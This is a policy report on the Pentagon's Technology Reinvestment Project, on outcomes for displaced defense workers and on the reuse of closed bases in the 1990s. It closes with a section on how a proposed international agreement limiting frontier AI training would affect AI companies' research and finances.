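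Some of the eight programs even let participants count money from other federal agencies toward their share of a project's cost. If a team contributed $5 million to a $10 million project, and $2 million of its share came from the Energy Department, taxpayers would pay $7 million, before any research tax credit. Program managers told Schmidt that they would favor teams that offered their own cash.

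### How much money the program awarded

The TRP funded three kinds of project. Development projects created new technology. Deployment projects spread existing technology and better business practices, mostly to small manufacturers. Education projects paid for courses in manufacturing engineering. The table compares Schmidt's first-year figures with whole-program totals from the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies.

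| Type of project | 1993 appropriation ($ millions) | Whole program ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 262 (54%) | 846 (74%) |
| Deployment | 190 (40%) | 233 (20%) |
| Education | 29 (6%) | 60 (5%) |
| Total | 481 | 1,139 |

The 1993 figure for development includes $95 million for regional alliances that could also do deployment work. Even so, the program moved toward development, because some members of Congress doubted that the other two kinds of project helped the military.

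ARPA held three competitions. In October 1993 President Clinton announced the first 41 winners, whose awards totaled about $140 million before final negotiations, according to MRS Bulletin's *Clinton Announces First Wave of Awards for Technology Reinvestment Project*. More winners from the same competition followed. By March 1995, with the third competition still to come, the Pentagon had made 251 awards worth $820 million.

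SSTI, which tracks government technology programs, puts the total for all three competitions at nearly $1 billion. Bischak's brief for Foreign Policy In Focus gives $1.4 billion for 1993 to 1997. His figure is higher partly because it includes the program that replaced the TRP in 1997, and it may also include administrative costs. The difference between SSTI's total and the $1.139 billion in the table is harder to explain, though some awards shrank after ARPA announced them.

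Stowsky reports that individual awards ranged from $130,000 to $80 million and averaged $5.8 million. But the 251 awards made by March 1995 averaged $3.3 million. His average probably describes the development projects, which were larger. The 133 development projects shared $846 million, an average of $6.4 million each.

### A rescue tool that sold and one that lost its funding

Hi-Shear Technology, of Torrance, California, made explosive devices and firing systems for aircraft, missiles and rockets. In October 1993 it won an $800,000 award to develop tools for freeing people from wrecked cars. Fire departments already used a bulky hydraulic cutter called the Jaws of Life. Hi-Shear powered its own cutter, the LifeShear, with explosive cartridges like the ones it made for ejector seats, which made the tool 70 percent lighter.

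Hi-Shear assembled the first LifeShear in December 1994 and had shipped 100 by the following March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prime Target* (1995). The company had spent $530,000 of federal money and $1.2 million of its own, and had hired 10 people. This was conversion in the narrow sense, because a military supplier used its own technology to make a civilian product. The LifeShear was also Hi-Shear's first commercial venture.

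One hundred cutters is a small number, however. *Technology Reinvestment Project* (Cooper 1995), a GAO official's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that company officials saw a potential market in the country's 32,000 fire departments. Three months of shipments can't show whether the LifeShear made money.

The second tool was a spreader, which forces bent metal apart. Hi-Shear's engineers found that the cartridges weren't powerful enough for it and added a system of gears. The Pentagon then withdrew about $250,000 that the company had expected for the spreader.

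According to Cooper's testimony, ARPA had justified the award as a way to keep explosives experts and machine shops in work in case the military needed them. The gears mattered because a spreader that relied less on explosives did less for that purpose. Walt Smith, Hi-Shear's general manager, said a spreader powered by cartridges alone would have been too heavy. Hi-Shear therefore lost its funding for choosing the design it thought firefighters would prefer. The company planned to finish the spreader with its own money and expected this to take an extra year.

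### Sensors, engines and displays

Infrared sensors let soldiers see in the dark by detecting heat. In the mid-1990s the military's best sensors had to be kept extremely cold and cost $30,000 to $40,000 each, so the services reserved them mainly for equipment such as tanks and helicopters. The TRP funded three competing approaches to a sensor that needed no cooling, with a target price of $1,000 to $10,000.

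The plan depended on civilian sales. The military bought about 10,000 infrared units a year, while the Potomac Institute estimated the potential civilian market at around 100,000. Firefighters could use the sensors to see through smoke, and factories could use them to detect overheating equipment. Manufacturers planned to cut or end their research if they couldn't find a larger market than the Pentagon.

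Loral, a military electronics company, led one of the three teams, with six other companies and a budget of $11.5 million from all sources. In 1996 uncooled sensors were still too expensive for wide use. They later became common in civilian equipment, including firefighters' cameras. But companies and the Army had been working on them before the TRP began, so it is unclear how much the program contributed to this success.

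Another project developed a turbo alternator, a small turbine that generates electricity for a hybrid vehicle. The Army wanted a tank engine that gave off less heat, so that enemy infrared sensors would have more trouble finding it. The same technology could power city buses that burned less fuel and polluted less. Stowsky was sure that the Pentagon would buy military hybrids. But in early 1997 no federal, state or local agency had a plan to buy the civilian version, so the project lacked the civilian half of the demand its designers had imagined. Advocates of planned conversion had warned about this problem when they asked for government purchases as well as research.

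Flat-panel displays had the opposite problem, since civilian demand was already enormous. One TRP team, adapting military surveillance optics to inspect displays for defects, estimated that the civilian market was 20 times the size of the military one. The TRP funded three ways of making advanced displays cheaply. It also handled some projects for the separate National Flat Panel Display Initiative, and these had to demonstrate their displays in equipment from several branches of the armed forces. This requirement helped win military support, but it gave engineers little reason to design what a laptop manufacturer would buy.

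ARPA often backed several approaches to the same problem so that it could move money to whichever worked best. For example, it backed two approaches to rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. Stowsky approved of this practice but doubted it would last, because officials would find it hard to abandon a project once they had told Congress it was vital to national defense.

### What the evaluations measured

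The fullest evaluation is *A Review of the Technology Reinvestment Project*, which the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies wrote with funding from the Pentagon. The institute examined 112 of the 133 development projects and left out deployment and education. SSTI's summary gives the main results:

- Companies had already commercialized 33 percent of the projects.
- They were expected to bring another 61 percent to market soon.
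- The military had adopted technology from 33 percent, compared with an estimated 18 percent for traditional Pentagon research.

The first figure is about 37 projects, a respectable result given that the research was only a few years old and many projects were still under way. But "commercialized" can mean anything from a first sale to a profitable product line, so the percentage doesn't show how large the new businesses were.

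The second figure is a forecast. If it had come true, 94 percent of the projects would have reached the market, an extraordinary record for new technology. The institute thanked company participants, ARPA's program managers and the military officials who oversaw projects for sharing their experience, and all of them had reasons to be optimistic. The Los Angeles companies that Flaming and Drayse surveyed had often been too optimistic about their own employment.

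The comparison with traditional research is more useful but still weak. The 21 missing projects don't change it much, because even if the military had adopted none of them, the rate would have been about 28 percent, still well above 18 percent. The comparison is weak mainly because the two groups of projects were different from the start. The TRP chose teams that could describe a product and a market within five years, while traditional military research includes work much further from use. The TRP's projects might have reached the military more often even if the program's methods had made no difference.

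A fair comparison would need similar projects that didn't get TRP money, such as those the program narrowly rejected. Researchers could have followed the teams just above and below the cutoff and compared what each group had developed five years later. In 1993, Schmidt had urged the program to copy the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program, which was making a serious effort to evaluate its own grants.

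The rules also changed with each competition, according to a statistical history of the program by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies. An average for all the projects therefore combines results from several sets of rules. The institute warned that the statistics in its history, such as the number of applicants, couldn't measure success or failure.

Bischak's assessment was much less favorable than that of the Pentagon's reviewers. He estimated that only 20 percent of the $1.4 billion, or $280 million, really served conversion. His brief doesn't explain how he classified projects or how he divided the cost of those with both military and civilian uses, so the 20 percent is best read as a conversion advocate's judgment.

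GAO classified projects in a third way. It chose 11 at random, reviewed their documents and visited the companies. The table shows why the three sets of results are hard to compare.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper, for GAO | 11 randomly chosen projects | 6 met a military need directly and 5 indirectly |
| Potomac Institute's review | 112 development projects | 33% commercialized, 33% in military use |
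| Bischak | $1.4 billion in spending | 20% served conversion |

These findings can all be true, because the same uncooled infrared sensor could count as military spending for Bischak, a direct military benefit for GAO, and, if a fire department bought one, a commercial success for the Potomac Institute. None of the three measured how many military workers or plants moved into civilian production.

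GAO's sample also had only 11 projects, so the true share that met a direct military need could have been anywhere from about a quarter to more than four-fifths. GAO counted preserving a part of the defense industry as an indirect benefit, which meant that almost any project that kept a military supplier in business could qualify.

### Whether companies would have invested anyway

A research grant can succeed technically and still accomplish nothing, if the company would have done the same work with its own money. What matters is the research that the grant added:

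Added research = total research with the grant − research the partners would have paid for without it

Participants in the TRP contributed an average of $1.33 for each federal dollar, for a total of $2.33.

| What the participants would have spent without the grant | Total with the grant | Research added by each federal dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.33 | $2.33 |
| $1.33 | $2.33 | $1.00 |
| $2.33 | $2.33 | Nothing |

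Officials could observe total spending but not what the participants would have spent on their own. A large matching contribution is therefore poor evidence that a grant caused the research. It may even be evidence against it, since a company eager to pay for a project is more likely to do it without help.

The program's rules made this problem worse. They required a commercial plan, private money and a likely market within five years. These requirements helped weed out hopeless projects, but they also favored the projects that private investors would find most attractive. If ARPA had avoided those projects, it would have risked repeating the dual-use programs of the 1980s.

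Many recipients had told Stowsky that the money only sped up work they had already planned. But the Potomac Institute found through case studies and questionnaires that without government support, most teams would not have undertaken their projects, or would have done so on a smaller scale. The institute concluded that dual-use programs could create products that would not otherwise exist.

These accounts are partly compatible, because a company that would have run a smaller project, or started it two years later, could truthfully give either answer. The participants also had a reason to tell an institute working for ARPA that ARPA's money had been important. Their admissions to Stowsky are somewhat more credible because they weakened the case for a program that was paying them.

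Hi-Shear's spreader is a rare case where the company's plans without the grant are known. After losing the money, Hi-Shear still intended to develop the tool but expected a delay of about a year. If that estimate was right, the $250,000 would have given firefighters a better tool about a year sooner. That may have justified the grant, but getting the tool a year earlier is worth much less than the tool itself.

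The program may also have influenced companies that won nothing. Several teams that had formed to enter the first competition stayed together after losing and won money in a later one. They didn't need a grant to keep their partnerships going, but the competition had brought them together, and an evaluation of winners alone would miss that benefit.

Stowsky thought supporters should have openly defended the grants as a way to speed up research. A country that develops a technology first may keep control of later improvements and make it hard for foreign companies to catch up. But he also saw advantages in being second, because a company can let others make the early mistakes. If being second is the better strategy, the government should help manufacturers adopt new technology quickly, wherever it comes from. The deployment projects provided this kind of help, but Congress was more skeptical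 of them than of the development projects.

### Why Congress turned against the program

The TRP began with an unusually broad group of supporters. It included businesses losing to foreign competitors, military researchers who worried about depending on foreign suppliers, and Democrats who wanted more public investment in industry. Unions and peace groups hoped it would save manufacturing jobs. These groups could all support the program in 1993 because no one had yet had to choose among their goals.

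The law encouraged the confusion by directing the nation's technology programs to supply the armed forces and preserve military research, but also to promote high-wage industries, retrain displaced workers and support state and local conversion efforts. ARPA judged proposals against these goals as a group. Cooper found that the selection process therefore provided no way to link a particular project to a particular goal.

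President Clinton's description of the TRP as "Operation Restore Jobs" made the problem worse, because research programs create jobs slowly. TRW's project to develop a precision laser for cutting and welding involved 20 companies, but only 12 TRW employees worked on it full time. Hi-Shear had added 10 jobs for $530,000 in federal money, or $53,000 each. At that rate, $1 billion in awards would have created about 19,000 jobs, compared with the 1.4 million that private military production lost between 1987 and 1996. Unions and peace groups soon lost interest.

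Business support was also weak. Military contractors didn't always want to share projects with commercial companies that might become competitors. The awards were small by their standards and required matching funds and regular reviews. Many companies preferred the tax incentives Republicans were offering, which were easier to get.

The way the TRP chose projects also lost it allies in Congress. In 1992 Congress had tried to direct almost 25 percent of the program's first-year money to particular technologies or projects, but the White House and the council insisted on open competition. This led to better decisions but gave members of Congress fewer local projects to defend. Stowsky contrasted the TRP with the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a Commerce Department program that advised small manufacturers. The Partnership had more than 40 centers in over 30 states, and the Republican Congress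 expanded it.

Critics mainly objected to the TRP's use of defense money. Its budget came from the Pentagon, so they could compare every award with training or weapons that the same money might have bought. They singled out projects such as a satellite-guided earthmover, although its developers said it would help the Army build airfields faster. Representative Bob Livingston, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, led Republicans who called the program a "slush fund". Senator Ted Stevens called it a waste of defense dollars on projects unrelated to defense, according to Laser Focus World's *Dual-use technology is still big business* (1997).

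GAO's findings suggest that this charge was exaggerated, since all 11 projects it examined had some connection to military needs. But the critics had a fair complaint about how ARPA chose projects. In the first two competitions, the Army, Navy and Air Force had no seats on the council and no part in choosing which technologies to fund. The Potomac Institute likewise found that most teams had identified a military use for their product, but that the idea had seldom come from the people who would use the product.

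Congress began tightening the rules in September 1994, while Democrats still controlled it, by requiring the three services to join the council and help evaluate proposals. After Republicans took over, the House voted in February 1995 to cancel the program's entire $502 million appropriation for that year, while the Senate voted to cut only $200 million. In April Congress required military representatives to make up a majority of each selection panel and told the Pentagon to report the military need behind every new project.

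ARPA responded by dropping deployment and education projects from the 1995 competition. It cut the number of technology areas from 13 to 8 and assigned military officers or officials to help manage six of them. Hi-Shear's spreader was canceled during this period. Pentagon officials said the tool did little for defense, and Republicans were saying the same about the TRP as a whole.

The uncertainty also hurt projects that kept their funding. Participants told the Potomac Institute that they needed stable budgets to persuade their boards to keep paying. A company can plan around a fixed grant that ends after three years, but it is much harder to justify its own contribution when Congress might cancel the federal share before the next payment. The institute recommended agreements that committed funds for several years.

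Stowsky thought the program might have survived if its supporters had tied it to public goals such as cleaner air or better emergency medicine, which many of its projects served. But the civilian agencies responsible for those goals didn't control the money, and none had promised to buy the results. The Pentagon had to defend the program and could do so only on military grounds.

### What replaced it

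The Pentagon ended the TRP as a separate program at the end of fiscal year 1996, although work continued on many projects that already had awards. In January 1997 the Pentagon announced plans for two smaller programs. Bischak complained that the replacement no longer even appeared to have a civilian purpose.

The new programs kept much of the TRP's method. SSTI lists three that adopted it, including the Dual Use Science and Technology Program and an initiative to use commercial parts to make weapons cheaper to operate. The Potomac Institute wanted to keep the cost sharing and flexible agreements but let companies decide whether to form teams. Some TRP teams had lost time because nobody was clearly in charge.

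The flexible agreements also spread to NASA, which had sent staff to learn how ARPA wrote them. The institute estimated that NASA signed one such agreement before 1994 and about 30 a year outside the TRP in 1994 and 1995.

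## What happened to displaced workers and closed bases

The dual-use programs did little for people who had already lost their jobs. Most of them relied on unemployment benefits, local job centers and the general economy. Towns that lost a military base got more organized help, including money from a Pentagon office to plan the base's reuse.

### The help a laid-off worker could get

A missile assembler who lost her job in 1992 could claim unemployment insurance, which normally lasted up to 26 weeks. Congress had temporarily added up to 26 more because of the recession. She could also go to a center funded under the Economic Dislocation and Worker Adjustment Assistance Act (EDWAA), the main federal program for people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs or plant closings. The federal government paid for the services, and local agencies decided what to offer.

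*Reemploying Defense Workers* (Thomas, Glass and Smith 1993), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, covers 13,110 former defense workers who used centers in nine states between 1988 and 1992. More than 85 percent received help looking for a job, but only about one in five took training. Managers and professionals made up 19 percent of the centers' users, compared with 35 percent of the people laid off by 13 large contractors.

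Some smaller funds were only for people affected by defense cuts. The Department of Labor ran 19 demonstration projects to test new kinds of help. Powers and Markusen put their cost at $11 million. Congress also funded retraining for displaced workers who wanted to become teachers, and scholarships for those who wanted to work in environmental cleanup. By July 1993, according to GAO, the Pentagon had committed nothing to the teaching program and only $3 million of the $20 million for environmental training.

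The $159 million of conversion money for private defense workers comes to roughly $110 for each private job lost between 1987 and 1996. The $3.4 billion for former soldiers and civilian Pentagon employees comes to about $3,400 for each government job lost. But the larger sum included early retirement, separation pay and health coverage, costs that in private industry the employer would pay, if anyone did. Employers could also receive up to $10,000 for hiring and training a former soldier.

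The $159 million is probably too low. Bischak based his estimate for 1994 to 1996 on special grants from a national reserve fund, so it leaves out defense workers who got help from the ordinary EDWAA money that went to every state. The $159 million also covers only 1993 onward, so it misses the $150 million that Congress set aside in 1990 for retraining. Adding that sum would nearly double the total for private workers, but the new total would still be less than a tenth of what former government employees received.

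In 1995, EDWAA spent an average of $5,620 per participant who found work. At that rate, $159 million would have helped about 28,000 people find jobs, equal to 2 percent of the private defense jobs lost.

### How laid-off workers fared

Nobody followed a national sample of displaced defense workers, so the evidence comes from particular companies and regions. The table shows four groups that Powers and Markusen compared. The New England pay figure comes from the original study.

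| Group | Share who had found work | Change in pay for those who found work |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 defense workers in Maine, Massachusetts and Vermont | 49% after 18 months | 18% lower (median) |
| 715 union members from Lockheed Martin in Georgia and Boeing in Seattle | 65% | 20% lower (average) |
| McDonnell Douglas workers in St. Louis | 45% after one year | 44% lower (average) |
| 132 Unisys workers in New Jersey | 27% after one year | 46% lower (average) |

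The results differ partly because the groups of workers were different. Half of the Unisys workers were in retraining after a year, and nearly a quarter of the union members had gone back to their old employer. Boeing's Seattle plants also built airliners, so not all of the jobs lost there were military.

The most detailed study is *The Costs of Defense-Related Layoffs in New England* (1995), by Yolanda Kodrzycki, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. She used the records of assistance centers that served former employees of contractors and military bases. After 18 months, 49 percent had found work, 30 percent were still looking or in training, and 21 percent had stopped using the centers. Some people in the last group had probably found jobs without telling the centers, so the true share in work was between 49 and 70 percent.

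Official placement rates were higher than the share of participants who found work because they left out people still in the program. Of the New England workers laid off in 1991 or earlier, 48 percent had found a job after two years, 28 percent had dropped out and about 25 percent were still enrolled. The federal formula excludes those still enrolled and divides 48 by 76, for a placement rate of 63 percent. So EDWAA's national rate of about 70 percent doesn't mean that 70 percent of the people who asked for help found work.

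Workers' chances of finding a new job depended heavily on when they were laid off. Of the people laid off in 1992, as the regional economy began to recover, 43 percent had found work within a year, compared with 22 percent of those laid off earlier. These figures exaggerate the improvement, because some of the centers' records began too late to include people from the earlier group who had found jobs quickly.

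Powers and Markusen estimated that most workers displaced from defense industries between 1987 and 1997 ended up in lower-paid jobs, and that a sizable minority lost at least half their earnings. Kodrzycki's data support the first claim. Among those who found work, 64 percent earned noticeably less per hour than before, 20 percent earned about the same and 16 percent earned more. The second claim is harder to support, because only 23 percent took a cut of more than 40 percent. Powers and Markusen also called pay cuts of 20 to 40 percent typical. That was the most common range in Kodrzycki's data, but only a quarter of the workers fell within it. None of these figures includes people who never found another job.

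The results in Los Angeles look worse but are harder to interpret. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry*, a study found that 60 percent of laid-off aerospace workers in the core of the city either remained unemployed or left the state. The study tracked people through unemployment insurance records and later jobs at California companies. People missing from those records may have given up looking for work, but they may also have retired, started a business or taken a better job in another state, so the 60 percent is not an unemployment rate.

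### Whether defense workers did worse than others

Many other Americans lost factory jobs in the same recession, so researchers had to compare the two groups to find out whether defense workers needed special help.

Thomas and colleagues compared how many defense workers and how many of all workers in mass layoffs used up their regular unemployment benefits. In the second half of 1990, the rate was 17 to 18 percent for both. In 1991 it was 21 percent for defense workers and 23 percent for all workers in mass layoffs. About 60 percent of the defense workers in their sample who found new jobs took a pay cut, nearly the same share as among all participants in the same federal program. But California was the only state that didn't take part in the layoff statistics, which is a serious gap given how many aerospace jobs the Los Angeles region lost.

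Research in California reached a similar conclusion. RAND's *Life After Cutbacks* tested the assumption that aerospace workers there had suffered more than workers in comparable industries. *Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers* used state administrative data and reported that some aerospace workers suffered substantially, but that their experiences were not much different from those of other workers who had made durable goods, such as machinery.

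RAND's researchers took the similar outcomes as a reason not to offer special programs for defense workers. Powers and Markusen accepted that the outcomes were similar but concluded that all displaced factory workers needed better help. The comparison can't settle that disagreement, because two groups can do equally badly. It may also understate the damage from defense cuts. If thousands of aerospace machinists were looking for work in Los Angeles, a machinist laid off by a civilian company would have had more trouble finding a job too.

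Losing a job was costly in any industry. Schoeni and Dardia (1997), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s*, followed 833,004 California workers between 1989 and 1994 and estimated that displaced workers lost 17 to 25 percent of their quarterly earnings in the long run. *Estimating the "True" Cost of Job Loss* matched a survey of displaced workers with California wage records from 1991 to 2000 and found significantly larger losses than the survey alone had shown.

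### Why so many workers took lower pay

Older workers had a much harder time finding new jobs. In New England, 56 percent of workers under 35 had found one within 18 months, compared with 31 percent of those 55 and older. Some of the older workers had probably retired. But even after Kodrzycki adjusted for education, local unemployment and other differences, workers 55 and older were only about 60 percent as likely as those under 45 to find a job in any given period.

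Many older workers kept their jobs in the first rounds of layoffs. At the 13 contractors that Thomas and colleagues surveyed, people earning less than $12.50 an hour were 15 percent of the hourly workforce but 51 percent of the hourly workers laid off, probably because union contracts protected seniority. As the cuts continued, companies began to lay off older and more specialized people, who had more trouble finding work.

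Many defense workers had also earned more than local employers would pay. In Massachusetts, the production and office workers in Kodrzycki's sample had averaged $13.90 an hour, 15 percent more than the state's manufacturing production workers. She estimated that if two otherwise similar workers' defense wages had differed by $1 an hour, their wages in new jobs would differ by only about 40 cents. The rest of the original difference might have come from seniority, a union contract or a welding skill that the new employer didn't need.

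More recent research suggests that losing a generous employer explains only a small part of displaced workers' lost earnings. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied workers in Washington State who lost their jobs during the recession of the late 2000s. Their earnings fell mainly because their hourly pay dropped and was slow to recover. The loss of pay premiums specific to the old employer explained only 17 percent of this. The study covers a different recession and isn't limited to defense workers, but it suggests many defense workers would have lost pay even if their old wages had been ordinary.

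Similar jobs were scarce. Among the workers from Massachusetts and Vermont who found new jobs, 93 percent had worked in manufacturing, but only 41 percent were known to have returned to it. California's list of occupations expected to add the most jobs in Los Angeles began with retail salespeople, office clerks, security guards and waiters. Thomas and Ong (2002), in *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers*, found that engineers displaced from California's aerospace industry were unemployed for long periods and earned less in their new jobs.

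The job centers were poorly equipped to help such people. Many of the centers had grown out of programs that taught basic skills to people with little work experience. Spending limits left little money for individual counseling, so staff often handed skilled machinists a standard list of growing occupations and asked them to choose a course. Training typically lasted 9 to 12 weeks. A longer course might have led to a better job, but regular unemployment benefits ran out after 26 weeks, and the median New England worker who found a job had taken 11 months to find it. In *Military Surplus* (The American Prospect, 2002), Laura Wolf-Powers cited the GI Bill, which pays for veterans' education, as evidence that longer schooling can make a major difference.

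But more training would not have solved the shortage of jobs. Officials at the New England centers asked Kodrzycki, "Retraining for what?" In Burbank, California, for example, the machinists' union used a Labor Department grant to train aerospace workers for companies that planned to make electric vehicles. The companies were counting on new emissions rules to create customers. When the government delayed the rules, the market struggled, and so did the companies the union had expected to hire its members.

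### Retraining shipyard workers in Groton

Electric Boat, the submarine builder in Groton, Connecticut, cut its production workforce from more than 8,000 in 1989 to fewer than 2,000. Peace activists and unions asked its owner, General Dynamics, to discuss new products, but management refused. Local officials tried to attract tourists instead. The nearby Foxwoods casino became the largest employer of the laid-off workers, but most jobs there paid less and didn't use their skills.

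In 1993 the shipyard's unions and a nonprofit labor institute began working on a better program. The local job-training agency joined them, and eventually managers did too. They surveyed employers and found that some Connecticut manufacturers were short of skilled workers, partly because older employees were retiring. Staff then helped each worker write a portfolio that described shipyard skills in terms other employers would understand. The state certified some workers for the construction trades. Others built on their experience with metal and wiring by taking short courses in computer-controlled machining or installing fiber-optic cable.

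The project addressed two of the main weaknesses of the standard program by starting from what workers already knew and checking which skills local companies wanted. Powers and Markusen considered it a national model, but they don't report how many people it placed, what it cost or what the new jobs paid, so its success is uncertain. It also could not create enough factory jobs, and manufacturing employment in the county fell from 32,000 to 22,000 between 1989 and 1996.

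### Training workers before a layoff

In one of the Labor Department's projects to prevent layoffs, state agencies and a regional education center helped managers at 12 defense companies on Long Island, New York, look for civilian customers and trained employees in teamwork and quality control. Six of the companies developed new commercial products, and five found new customers for existing or modified products.

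The project reported 243 new jobs and 458 jobs saved. The Labor Department's grant was at most $1 million, or about $1,400 for each of the 701 jobs. That figure excludes money from the Commerce Department and the companies themselves, so it is not directly comparable to EDWAA's higher figure of $5,620 for each person placed. Saved jobs are also harder to verify than new ones, because some companies would have kept their workers without help.

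Training before a layoff can also help workers who still lose their jobs, because they can take a useful new skill to another employer. A count of jobs saved doesn't include this benefit, and Powers and Markusen acknowledged that nobody could measure it. But the approach depends on a company that wants to change, and it would have been little use in Groton, where management had rejected the idea.

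### How communities reused closed bases

Starting in 1988, an independent commission drew up lists of bases to close, each of which Congress could reject only as a whole. By mid-1993 Congress had approved closing 120 major facilities, and the commission had recommended 32 more. Another round followed in 1995.

The Pentagon's Office of Economic Adjustment gave affected communities grants to plan what to do with the land and buildings. Since 1961 it had helped more than 100 communities, which turned old bases into airports, colleges, industrial parks, prisons and wildlife refuges. The office required local officials in charge of job training to plan with those in charge of attracting business. Displaced contractor employees rarely benefited from such joint planning. A New Jersey economic development official told researchers, "Anything to do with laid off workers we don't get involved with."

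Planning alone did not create jobs, and money for construction was often slow to arrive. Communities could apply to the Economic Development Administration for help with roads, water systems and new buildings. The Office of Technology Assessment surveyed seven communities that had applied and found that five had waited more than 18 months. Community programs received only about 2 percent of the money in the five-year conversion plan of 1993.

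Pollution also caused delays. Federal law generally required the government to clean up contaminated land before transferring ownership, and many bases had decades of spilled fuel and solvents. Contamination could also limit what a community did with a site it already controlled. GAO described a $4.5 million conversion grant meant to turn two old buildings into a center for advanced machining. The site contained toxic waste, and the Environmental Protection Agency had set strict conditions on its reuse. The Commerce Department's inspector general doubted that the money could save the project.

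In New England, a base closing could hurt workers badly in the short run. Employment at the region's bases, including military personnel, fell from 64,500 in 1989 to 44,100 in 1994. In Maine it fell by half, and half of that loss came in 1994, when Loring Air Force Base closed. Loring was in a remote northern county where unemployment was already about 9 to 11 percent. After allowing for local unemployment and workers' age and education, Kodrzycki found that Loring's former civilian employees were only 38 percent as likely as other displaced defense workers to find a job in a given period. Officials estimated that about a fifth of Loring's former civilian employees had moved away, many because their military spouses were being transferred to other bases.

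Former base employees who found new work lost much less pay than factory workers did. The median worker from outside manufacturing, a group made up mainly of former base employees, earned as much per hour in the new job as in the old one, while the median manufacturing worker earned 20 percent less. Base employees in Maine had often earned modest wages, which local employers could match more easily.

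### Why bases were easier to reuse than weapons plants

Civilians can use much of what a military base contains. An airline can use the runway, and a college can use the barracks and classrooms. A weapons plant may also have useful land and buildings, but its most valuable assets are specialized machines and people who know how to make one kind of product. To use these for civilian work, a company needs a new product and customers for it.

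The government also owned the bases and had decided to leave, so communities knew the property would become available. A contractor, however, could keep a half-empty plant for years in the hope of another order, and members of Congress could help it get one. Nobody else could plan for the site until the company gave up.

The workforces also differed. Most soldiers moved to another base or left the service with government benefits, and many had no reason to stay in the area. Their departure hurt local shops and landlords, but they didn't all compete for local jobs. Laid-off factory workers were more likely to own homes and have children in local schools, and many in New England were reluctant to move even when the centers offered relocation help.

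But successfully reusing a base didn't necessarily help the people who had worked there, because a prison or an airport might open years later and hire people with different skills. By the definitions used for companies, such reuse converts land and buildings much more than workers.

Naval shipyards combined the problems of a base with those of a factory. Congress set aside $50 million to plan the conversion of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, more than the $30 million that the Office of Economic Adjustment received for the whole country in 1993. By the end of July 1993, the Pentagon had committed none of the $50 million.

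## What the record implies for redirecting AI companies

Redirecting an AI company would differ from converting a weapons plant. Defense contractors lost their main customer and needed new ones. Under an agreement to limit frontier AI, companies would keep their customers but have to stop some of their most expensive research and find other work for the people and chips doing it. No government has tried this, so any account of how the companies would respond must be inferred from their finances, the text of proposed agreements and the experience of the 1990s.

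### What one proposed agreement would ban and allow

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. The researchers concede that governments don't yet have the political will to sign, but the draft is specific enough to show which parts of an AI company's business could continue.

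Most of the draft's limits apply to training, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and computers against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of a model built before the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
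| Training with more than 10²² FLOP but less than those limits | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors approve it and it uses only listed techniques |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Running existing models for customers | Allowed on monitored chips |

These limits are low by the standards of the leading companies and would leave the largest training clusters with almost no permitted training to do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit for a new model. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the new-model limit. At the same efficiency, a cluster of 10,000 would reach it in a little over a day, and would reach the limit for retraining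 an older model in about three hours.

However, the limits may now be too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a company in December 2026 would need only about a quarter of the computing to reach the level of ability that the limit allowed in August 2025.

The draft also restricts some research, because better methods get more out of the same chips. The restrictions cover methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

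The draft encourages research for specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, materials science and robots that do particular tasks. The technical body could also approve larger training runs for uses such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

A company could keep selling the models it had when the agreement began and build new software around them. But according to the notes to the draft, the research ban would need to cover better algorithms for running models as well as for training them. Some of a company's work on serving its customers more cheaply might therefore be restricted.

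According to the draft's notes, the United States might use its power to take private property when bringing chips into monitored facilities, and the Constitution would require it to pay the owners. But the draft would let companies keep owning their data centers, and a company that kept its chips and lost only the right to train large models on them might have a much weaker claim to payment. For researchers, the notes cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work.

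### What AI companies sell and what they spend

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a market-research profile that draws on the amended filing, the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who pay for what they use provided 79 percent of this and subscribers 21 percent. Both groups use its Claude models to write software, analyze documents and do other office work. Nearly all of this work could continue under the draft, as long as Anthropic used existing models.

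Much of Anthropic's spending goes toward new models. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of that is estimated to have gone to serving customers. According to R&D World, its total research and development budget for those six months was $9.74 billion, more than several of the largest drug companies spend.

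*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the same period. Together, these figures imply that for every $100 of revenue, Anthropic spent about $60 on research and development and $44 on everything else, and lost $4.

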